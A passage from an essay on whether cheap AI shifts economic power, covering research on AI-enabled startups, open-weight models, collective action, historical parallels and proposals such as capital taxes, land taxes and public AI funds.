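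A founder who once needed a programmer, a marketer and a bookkeeper can now manage without some of them. *AI as "Co-founder"* (Cai, Gu and colleagues, 2025) examined more than 12 million firms registered in China between 2021 and 2024. It compared areas of about five square kilometres where somebody had filed an AI patent in the 2010s with others in the same city. After ChatGPT's release, each area with AI patents gained about five more new firms per quarter, which adds up to 6% of all new firms in the country. Small firms accounted for the whole increase, and a larger share of founders were starting their first business.

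*Prompted to Start* (Bena, Bian and Giannetti, 2026) found a similar effect in the United States. Industries whose tasks people often give to AI had 20% more new firms than other industries, including in regions with little venture capital. The firms started small, but there were so many that employment in new firms still rose by 7%.

Founders gained more from this than junior staff did. *Generative AI and Entrepreneurship* (Gupta, Qian and colleagues, 2026) found that existing American startups whose work AI could do cut jobs, mostly junior ones, within two quarters of ChatGPT's release. The people who lost these jobs were unemployed for longer and moved to jobs that paid less.

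Making it easier to start a firm doesn't necessarily change who succeeds. *Generative AI Fuels Solo Entrepreneurship, but Teams Still Lead at the Top* (Kim, Kang and Song, 2026) examines about 160,000 launches on Product Hunt, a website where people present new software and vote on it. Launches rose by 40% in the year after ChatGPT's release, and by 2025 launches by solo founders had grown nearly 90% more than launches by teams. Yet teams' share of each day's top ten rose from 50% to 53%. About 97% of solo founders released no update within a year, up from 95%.

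The rankings may understate what solo founders achieved, because a team of five can ask more friends to vote. The number of places in the top ten is also fixed, so if the number of launches doubles, the average founder's chance of reaching it halves, even if every product improves. Products also compete for a limited amount of customer attention, which AI does not increase.

AI also helped least in industries that need expensive equipment, as the Utrecht founder's panel factory does. In China, slightly fewer construction and manufacturing firms opened in areas where AI skills were common.

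The best reply comes from a trial in which AI replaced some outside finance. *Mapping AI into Production* (Kim, Kim and Koning, 2026) describes the trial, which involved 515 fast-growing startups. All of them received AI models, computing credits and technical training, according to *Everyone Has AI. Which Firms are Going to Win?* from the Digital Data Design Institute at Harvard. A randomly chosen group also studied how other companies had reorganised their work around AI. Compared with the rest, these firms found 44% more uses for AI, earned 1.9 times as much revenue and sought 39.5% less outside investment, while employing no more people.

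Investors have less power over founders who need less of their money, and case studies are easy to share. But the largest gains went to the most successful tenth of firms, and every firm in the trial already had a team, a product idea and the skills to join a selective programme. The result is therefore better evidence about promising startups than about people with nothing to start from.

### Models that anyone can download

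A small firm that builds on AI depends on its supplier, and the June order against Anthropic showed that customers can lose a model overnight. Open-weight models reduce that dependence because anyone can download the trained parameters and run them on their own hardware. The developer can't later withdraw a downloaded copy or raise its price.

Hirji writes that an open-weight equivalent now follows each leading model after about four months, although the best closed models remain ahead. Sebastian Raschka's *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* identifies Kimi K3.1 Pro, from the Chinese company Moonshot, as the strongest open-weight model in early December 2026. American companies use Chinese open-weight models because they are cheap and easy to adapt. The Record reported in November 2026 that the Republican chairmen of two House committees had named Airbnb, DoorDash and the maker of the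 coding tool Cursor as examples of such companies. The chairmen consider this use a security risk and want to keep the models out of federal contract work.

Open-weight models limit what other suppliers can charge, but the limit depends on how much the task is worth. On Amazon's coding test, its open-weight model Ergo completed 65% of tasks and Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 completed 85%, while Ergo cost a tenth as much, The Rundown AI reported in December 2026. Suppose an attempt costs €1 with Opus and 10 cents with Ergo. If a completed task is worth €20, the extra 20 percentage points are worth €4, so Anthropic could charge up to €4.10 before the customer did better with Ergo. If the task is worth only €2, the limit is 50 cents, so the customer already does better with Ergo. Competition from open models therefore protects people with low-value tasks from high prices better than it protects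 people whose work is worth a lot.

Running a large model also takes expensive hardware. Large 4, an open-weight model from the French company Mistral, has a trillion parameters. At one byte each, they take up a terabyte of memory, which requires 13 of Nvidia's H100 chips. Two standard servers, with 16 of these chips in total, would cost about $330,000 a year at the March 2026 rent of $2.35 an hour per chip. Most small firms will therefore pay a hosting company that spreads the cost over many customers. They still depend on someone else's chips, but if one host turns them away, they can take the same model to another.

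Developers can also stop releasing weights. In November 2026, Alibaba, whose earlier open-weight models were popular, withheld the weights of its new Qwen4-Max. Firms could keep using the old models, but those models would fall further behind new ones each month.

The strongest models are not for sale. Axios reported in November 2026 that OpenAI and Anthropic both hold models far more powerful than their public ones. OpenAI used an unreleased model to produce its 722 mathematical manuscripts. Ekonom's *AI dá všem luxus minulosti*, a Czech opinion piece, takes this as a sign that able young founders will face competitors who can mass-produce the abilities the founders hoped would give them a lead.

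For most buyers, a delay of several months matters little. Roodman and Bye estimate that the price of a new level of performance falls 75-fold in a year, so someone who waits four months would pay about a quarter as much. The delay matters far more where only the first to succeed is rewarded, as with patents. AI companies have a strong reason to sell their best models, since they need the income to pay for chips. But according to Axios, some of their employees doubt that the newest models are safe to release, and staff are debating whether to keep future ones for internal use.

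### Organising through AI agents

People who are weak individually can become powerful by acting together. The economist Mancur Olson explained in *The Logic of Collective Action* (1965) that large groups often fail to do so because members share in the gains whether or not they help. Suppose the owner of a business park wants to raise the rent of 20 small firms by €1,000 a year each. Together they would save €20,000 a year by resisting, but a tenant who spent three weeks organising the others would save only €1,000 of that.

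AI agents could do that work in an afternoon. They could contact every tenant, find terms that suit them all and collect their promises to refuse the increase. Each promise would bind only if at least 15 tenants signed, so nobody would risk resisting alone.

The owner has agents too. If 16 tenants sign, he can break the agreement by persuading two of them to leave it. The tenants might each put down a €2,000 deposit, which they would lose if they left the agreement. But the owner could reimburse the two who left and still come out ahead in the first year, because the other 18 tenants would pay him €18,000 more.

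Trammell and Patel raise a larger version of this idea, in which AI helps governments agree on taxing capital. AI might detect broken promises sooner and make threats of punishment more believable. They call this a "tenuous hope", and the hope is no stronger for tenants or workers. Larger deposits would help the tenants in the example, but small firms may not have the money.

Workers who organise also need something to withhold. Belgian miners could stop the mines in 1893 because nobody else could dig the coal. If machines did all such work, as *The Intelligence Curse* predicts, even a perfectly organised strike would not halt production.

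### The power to destroy

Trammell and Patel answer that power may come from being "sufficient for destruction" as well as from being necessary for production. Many people fear that AI will let more and more individuals cause enormous harm, for example with biological weapons. Trammell and Patel suggest that a much milder form of this power might let ordinary people demand a say in laws and in who gets what. They compare shared power to fitness, which used to be a by-product of physical work. When work no longer kept people fit, they started going to the gym, and a society could similarly set out to preserve shared power after labour stopped providing it.

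But a threat of destruction is a poor replacement for a strike. A strike needs thousands of people to agree and give up their wages, and they can end it the next day. One person can carry out an attack, so the most reckless people decide whether one happens. If 10 million people had the means and one in a million used it each year, there would be ten attacks a year. Governments would respond with surveillance and force, and most citizens would probably support them. Trammell and Patel do not want anyone to be able to cripple the world, and they acknowledge that such blackmail is illegal today. They think that "some imagination" could produce a safer arrangement, but they do not describe one.

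There is also some evidence that advice alone does not give people dangerous abilities. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong et al., 2026) reports a randomised trial with 153 novices in a real laboratory. AI help made no significant difference to whether they completed a core set of tasks, so it did not replace practical skill. The trial was too small to rule out a modest effect, and AI has improved a great deal since mid-2025.

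### What printing and the internet spread

Printing also made books cheaper, cutting prices by about two-thirds between 1450 and 1500. Transformer's *History suggests the AI backlash will fail* recounts how Filippo de Strata, who preferred books copied by hand, asked the doge of Venice to ban the press, and the doge ignored him. The Catholic Church lost much of its control over what people read about religion. In *Printing and Protestants*, Jared Rubin (2014) estimated that cities with a press by 1500 were at least 29 percentage points more likely to be Protestant by 1600.

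Printing did much less to spread land or weapons. In 1525, rebellious German peasants published the Twelve Articles, which demanded access to forests and streams and an end to serfdom. Printers produced about 25,000 copies within two months. The lords' armies crushed the revolt that year and killed perhaps 100,000 people, and most lords kept their forests.

A press is also a heavy machine that officials can find. In 1557, the English crown gave a London guild, the Stationers' Company, control over nearly all printing. A decree of 1586 allowed only two presses outside London, one each in Oxford and Cambridge. England's licensing law did not lapse for good until 1695.

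The internet removed the need for a printing press, and for a while it helped newcomers overtake established companies. Cai and colleagues note that the wave of new firms beginning in the mid-1990s produced Google and Amazon, and later Facebook. Anyone can now publish to the whole world at almost no cost, but these companies largely determine who sees what is published and collect much of the advertising money. Control over the network's infrastructure also became concentrated. Roughly a fifth of the web uses the services of one company, Cloudflare. According to Hirji, Cloudflare changed its default settings in 2025 to block AI companies from collecting web pages unless they pay.

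The internet also made it easier to organise. In January 2011, Egyptians used Facebook to call protests against President Hosni Mubarak. The government cut off nearly all internet access within days, but the crowds kept growing, and Mubarak resigned in February after the army stopped supporting him. In 2013, the army removed the country's first freely elected president.

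## Which rules about scarce inputs would change who holds power?

Cheap AI would leave land, chips and grid connections with their present holders unless governments taxed those holders, spread ownership or changed the rules on access. Similarly, Egypt's army still had its weapons when protesters had Facebook. The effect of each proposal depends on which input it covers, whether it shifts control or only income, and how easily owners can avoid it.

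| Proposal | Input | What shifts | How owners could escape |
|---|---|---|---|
| Progressive capital tax | Machines, chips, company shares | Income; control too if people receive shares | Invest elsewhere, or move |
| Land tax | Land | Income | Hardly at all, except by disputing valuations |
| Tax on rents | Anything scarce | Income | Present rent as a reward for risk |
| Public fund with voting shares | AI companies | Income to the public, control to the fund's managers | Build companies abroad |
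| Public computing centres | Compute | Access | Large firms apply through small ones |
| Reserved grid connections | Energy | Access | Large users split into small applicants |
| Automatic approval of late permits | Institutional access | Some control, from officials to applicants | Officials refuse just before the deadline |

### Taxing capital that can leave

Trammell and Patel favour a high tax on capital, with rates that rise with wealth. They think full automation would weaken one objection to it, because society would no longer need to encourage hard work by letting people keep most of what they earn. But taxing capital would slow growth more than it does now. If machines can build more machines without workers, any fall in saving caused by the tax would slow growth for as long as the tax lasts.

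Suppose machines earn 20% of their value a year after the cost of wear, and their owners reinvest 80% of those earnings, so the economy grows 16% a year. If a government takes a quarter of the earnings and gives it to people who spend it all, growth drops to 12%. After 20 years, the economy is about half as large as it would have been. People who own nothing might still prefer this, since they would otherwise get no share of the larger economy.

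Investors would also find it easier to move their capital abroad. Trammell and Patel imagine an investor with equal amounts of capital in two countries, one of which raises its tax. The investor leaves the existing machines where they are but sends all new investment to the other country. At a return of 5% a year, the low-tax country has twice as much of the investor's capital as the high-tax country after about eight years. At 100%, this takes seven months. Rapid depreciation also speeds up the shift. If chips lose 30% of their value each year and the investor replaces them only in the low-tax country, the same shift takes one year even at a 5% return.

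Robot factories would not need a skilled local workforce either, so they could go almost anywhere. Today's tax havens are easy to threaten because their economies are small. The United States got Switzerland to give up its bank secrecy after a 2010 law threatened a 30% tax on payments to banks that hid American customers. But a haven full of robot factories could outgrow the countries trying to punish it. Trammell and Patel therefore think the tax would need an international agreement, which they expect to become harder to reach. They think it is better to tax large inheritances than the wealth of living people, because about half of what people leave is money they didn't live long enough to spend.

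California's attempt at a wealth tax shows that people can relocate, not just machines. Proposition 40 would have imposed a one-time 5% tax on the wealth of anyone worth more than $1 billion who lived in the state on 1 January 2026. Google's co-founder Sergey Brin moved to Nevada shortly before that date and gave $102 million to the campaign against the tax, according to Ynetnews' *The 'Avengers' won*. Had he stayed, he would have owed about $13 billion on his estimated fortune of $260 billion. A Stanford study reported by CBS News found that departing billionaires had removed about 30% of the wealth the state could have taxed, and estimated that the tax might raise only $30 billion instead of the $100 billion its supporters expected. The economists Daron Acemoglu and Joseph Stiglitz nevertheless supported the tax.

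In November, 52% of California voters rejected the billionaire tax, and a narrow majority approved Proposition 42, which bans new state taxes on financial assets. Only another popular vote can undo the ban, according to WFTV's *A California billionaire tax proposal faced a major setback*. Opponents of the tax had raised more than $333 million, over ten times as much as supporters. This shows how much the owners of capital can spend on the rules that apply to them, though it doesn't prove that money decided the result, since the governor and the largest teachers' union also opposed the tax. Taxes on high incomes did better that month. Washington's voters kept a 9.9% tax on household income above $1 million, and Colorado's adopted a rate of 8.4% above the same level. Neither tax applies to the value of assets that their owners haven't sold.

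### Taxing land and rents

Governments can tax land heavily because it can't be moved. If a plot rents for €10,000 a year and the government takes €8,000 of the rent, someone will still want to own it, but a tax of €12,000 would make it worthless. This is why Trammell and Patel say that a resource tax can't raise more than resources earn, which is now about 5% of world income. Urban land raises the limit, because moving a whole city's residents and businesses would be difficult. Trammell and Patel expect this advantage to shrink as capital becomes more mobile.

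A land tax leaves the owner in charge of the land, but it can weaken his bargaining position. If the owner of an empty workshop in Utrecht must pay €8,000 a year in land tax whether or not he has a tenant, he has more reason to accept the founder's terms. *Redistributive Policies for the Times of Transformative AI* adds that electricity would also be relatively easy to tax, since meters already record its use. Unlike a land tax, an electricity tax can drive data centres abroad.

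The same reasoning applies to any rent. Anton Korinek and Joseph Stiglitz argued in 2017 that the gains from AI would eventually go to the owners of whichever input nobody can reproduce (*Korinek & Stiglitz — AI, Innovator Rents and Non-Distortionary Redistribution*). Governments could then tax those owners and compensate everyone who had lost income, without reducing the input's supply. Korinek and Stiglitz also suggested shorter patents, stronger competition law and more publicly funded research, which would prevent some rents instead of taxing them.

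The hard part is telling rent from the return that persuades people to invest. Korinek and Lockwood (2026) base their advice on this distinction in *Public Finance in the Age of AI*. For example, a factory might cost €10 million and earn €2 million a year because it has a scarce grid connection. If its investors require €800,000 a year, the rent is €1.2 million. A 70% tax on the rent would leave them €1.16 million, so they would still build the factory, but a 70% tax on all profit would leave them only €600,000, which is too little for them to build it.

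But suppose the project had only one chance in four of earning anything. Investors would then need €3.2 million a year from a success to average €800,000. A tax office that looked only at the successful factory would wrongly count €2.4 million a year as rent. AI companies make many such bets, and their owners have a strong incentive to exaggerate the risks they took.

Korinek and Lockwood would rely mainly on taxing consumption while AI replaces labour. A 100% consumption tax doubles prices, so income and savings buy half as much. It therefore works like a 50% tax on wages and land rents combined with a one-time 50% levy on existing capital, and it doesn't penalise saving. But capital owners who spend little pay little of the tax and keep control of their capital.

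They also consider a later stage in which AI systems own all the capital and spend or reinvest what they earn without any human consuming it. In their simplest model, the best annual tax on that capital equals the rate at which people discount the future, about 4% a year. If the capital would otherwise grow by 20% a year, a 4% tax still lets it grow by 15%, whereas a 15% tax lets it grow by only 2%. The higher tax raises more at first, but the lower one raises more per year after about 11 years. The model assumes that a government could still collect taxes from machines that owned all the capital. In Emerson's terms, it is unclear what would make those machines depend on the government.

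### Which policies would reduce inequality most?

*Redistributive Policies for the Times of Transformative AI* compares these proposals in a single model:

Y = F(K, G(H, AI))

In one economic model, human thinking and the work of AI software combine into a single cognitive input, which is a complement to physical capital, including chips and robots. Once AI can do all the thinking, software becomes plentiful and hardware limits output, so hardware's share of income approaches 100% and software's share approaches zero.

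The model's measure of inequality weights unequal ownership of capital by the square of capital's share of income. If that share rises from 35% to 100%, unequal ownership counts about eight times as much. The paper therefore ranks "universal basic capital", which gives everyone a stake in productive assets, above the alternatives. A tax on capital that pays for a universal income reduces income inequality but leaves ownership as unequal as before. Taxes on land, energy and consumption reduce income inequality less reliably. A tax on AI output, measured in tokens, helps at first but eventually becomes irrelevant because it falls on the input that has become abundant.

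The ranking follows largely from the assumption that hardware will be scarcer than anything else. The model doesn't include land or energy, so it can't show whether their owners would eventually matter more. It also leaves out each policy's effects on growth and the question of who would vote the shares.

The paper also discusses a proposal by Larsen and colleagues to cap the production of robots and compute, auction permits to build them, and share the proceeds among all citizens. Companies would find this harder to evade than a tax because they would have to pay before they build. The paper treats the permits as equivalent to a capital tax with a universal income, but they would affect power very differently, because whoever set the cap would decide how fast the whole industry could grow.

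### A payment or a vote

Suppose the business park with 20 small tenants makes a profit of €400,000 a year. The city could tax half the profit and give each tenant €10,000, or it could give each tenant 2.5% of the shares, which would pay the same amount in dividends. Then a data-centre company offers to buy the park's grid connection, which would force the tenants out. With the shares, the tenants hold half the votes and can block the sale if they all vote together, while the cash payment gives them no vote. If the city holds the shares for them, they still get the dividends, but city officials decide whether to sell.

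Universal basic capital can fail if people sell their shares. Russia gave its citizens privatisation vouchers in 1992, and many sold them cheaply because they needed cash immediately. *Redistributive Policies for the Times of Transformative AI* therefore says that people should not be able to sell or accumulate their stakes. That would keep ownership dispersed, but people in urgent need could not sell their stakes for cash.

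Alaska's oil fund pays residents an income without giving them a vote on what it owns. The payment was $3,284 in 2022 and $1,000 in 2025, according to the findings in the *American A.I. Sovereign Wealth Fund Act*, a bill that Senator Bernie Sanders introduced in June 2026. The bill would take control as well as income, by requiring any company with more than $200 million in yearly AI revenue to issue enough new shares to give a public fund half of every class of its stock.

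Including every share class matters because, at Anthropic, the fund would then get half the votes of the founders' special class as well as half the ordinary votes. The founders' company would have about 25% of the votes on general matters, down from 50.1%. The fund could block any decision that needed a majority, but would need at least one other vote to pass one.

The fund would be worth about $7 trillion and pay each American more than $1,000 a year, according to The New Republic's *Bernie Sanders Unveils Plan for Public Ownership of AI*. That payment assumes the fund distributes 5% of its value each year. The bill says payouts must not require the fund to sell shares, and fast-growing companies often pay dividends well below 5%. Dividends of 1% would provide only about $200 a person each year. The fund could press companies to pay more, but they would then have less to spend on chips.

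Seven commissioners would manage the fund and vote its shares. The president would appoint them from lists drawn up by congressional leaders and could remove them only for misconduct or neglect. No more than four could belong to one party, and the commissioners would have to publish their votes. If they decided by majority, four people would direct half the votes at every large American AI company. Four of Anthropic's founders can already control most shareholder decisions at that company. Unlike those founders, the commissioners would answer to elected politicians, but they would control far more.

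The American Action Forum, a think tank that opposes the bill, warns that government directors with the same goals on every company's board could lead rivals to act together. The bill forbids such coordination, but the think tank doubts that anyone could enforce the ban. Other critics expect AI companies to move abroad, according to Columbia Gorge News. The Congressional Research Service's *AI Investments and Potential Government Stakes in Private AI Firms* (2026) notes that companies might challenge the transfer as unconstitutional. Congress has not passed the bill.

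Public ownership could also make a government less willing to restrain AI companies. Axios' *Trump the dealmaker wants a slice of the AI boom* (2026) calculates that a 2% stake in a $3 trillion company is worth $60 billion, which gives officials a financial reason to help it grow. President Trump has discussed such voluntary stakes. His administration has already taken stakes in more than a dozen companies, sometimes by converting government loans into shares, according to the American Action Forum. OpenAI proposed a public wealth fund in April 2026 and might donate shares to start it. In the Council on Foreign Relations' *Why Washington Is Considering a Stake in OpenAI*, one speaker suggested that OpenAI's chief executive might be trying to win the government's favour. A company that offers a stake can also choose one too small to threaten its founders' control.

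Britain launched a £500 million public fund in 2026 to invest in domestic AI start-ups, according to the Congressional Research Service. The fund could help newcomers, but it is tiny compared with what the largest companies spend. Trammell and Patel also propose making it easier for small investors to pool their money and for young companies to sell shares to the public. Both changes would spread income from AI, though the managers of a pooled fund would usually cast its shareholder votes.

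### Sharing access instead of ownership

A government can also weaken owners by giving their customers another supplier. The European Union plans to build AI "gigafactories", large computing centres that could offer European firms an alternative to American suppliers. How widely this spreads power depends on who gets to use the centres. OpenAI's Sam Altman suggested in 2024 that everyone could receive a share of computing capacity to use, sell or give away. If a public centre had 100,000 chips and divided their time equally among the EU's 450 million people, each person would get about two chip-hours a year, worth less than $5 at the March 2026 rent. The same chips could let 6,250 small firms run Mistral's Large 4 all year, using 16 chips each.

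Concentrating access in selected firms makes it more useful but gives power to the officials who select them. A lottery among qualified applicants would reduce that power, as would giving firms a right to keep their capacity for several years. The centre would still depend on chip makers and the electricity grid.

Grid operators face a similar choice when they allocate connections. Suppose an operator in Utrecht has 10 megawatts to offer. A data centre bids €1,000 a year per kilowatt, while small firms that need 250 kilowatts each can afford only €300 per kilowatt. In an auction, the data centre would buy all 10 megawatts for €10 million a year. If the operator instead reserved 2 megawatts for small firms, revenue would fall to €8.6 million. The public would give up €1.4 million a year so that eight small firms could operate without renting from someone who already has a connection.

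A yearly fee for reserved capacity would also discourage owners from holding connections they don't use, and it would take some of the rent that the owner of the empty workshop now gets from the queue. Taking back unused capacity would go further, but owners might then waste electricity to keep their claim. The rules already in force in the Netherlands and Texas do less for small newcomers, since the Dutch list favours public needs and the Texas conditions favour applicants with money.

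Easier licensing could help newcomers while costing owners only their protection from competition. Officials could publish their criteria, accept any qualified applicant and explain each refusal. The law could also stop them from delaying decisions. The EU's 2006 Services Directive treats many applications as approved if the authority misses its deadline, with exceptions for reasons such as public safety. Dutch law applied a similar rule to ordinary building permits until 2024, so the panel factory's founder can no longer rely on it.

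Automatic approval becomes riskier when AI lets people submit far more applications than an office can read, because unsound ones could pass unexamined. Officials might protect themselves by refusing everything they had not read. The rule would work better if it covered only projects whose mistakes are easy to reverse, and if the office also used AI to check applications. Established companies may argue that safety requires strict criteria, and sometimes they will be right. But they know which tests they can already pass, so a regulator that lets them write the criteria may keep out the newcomers the reform was meant to help.
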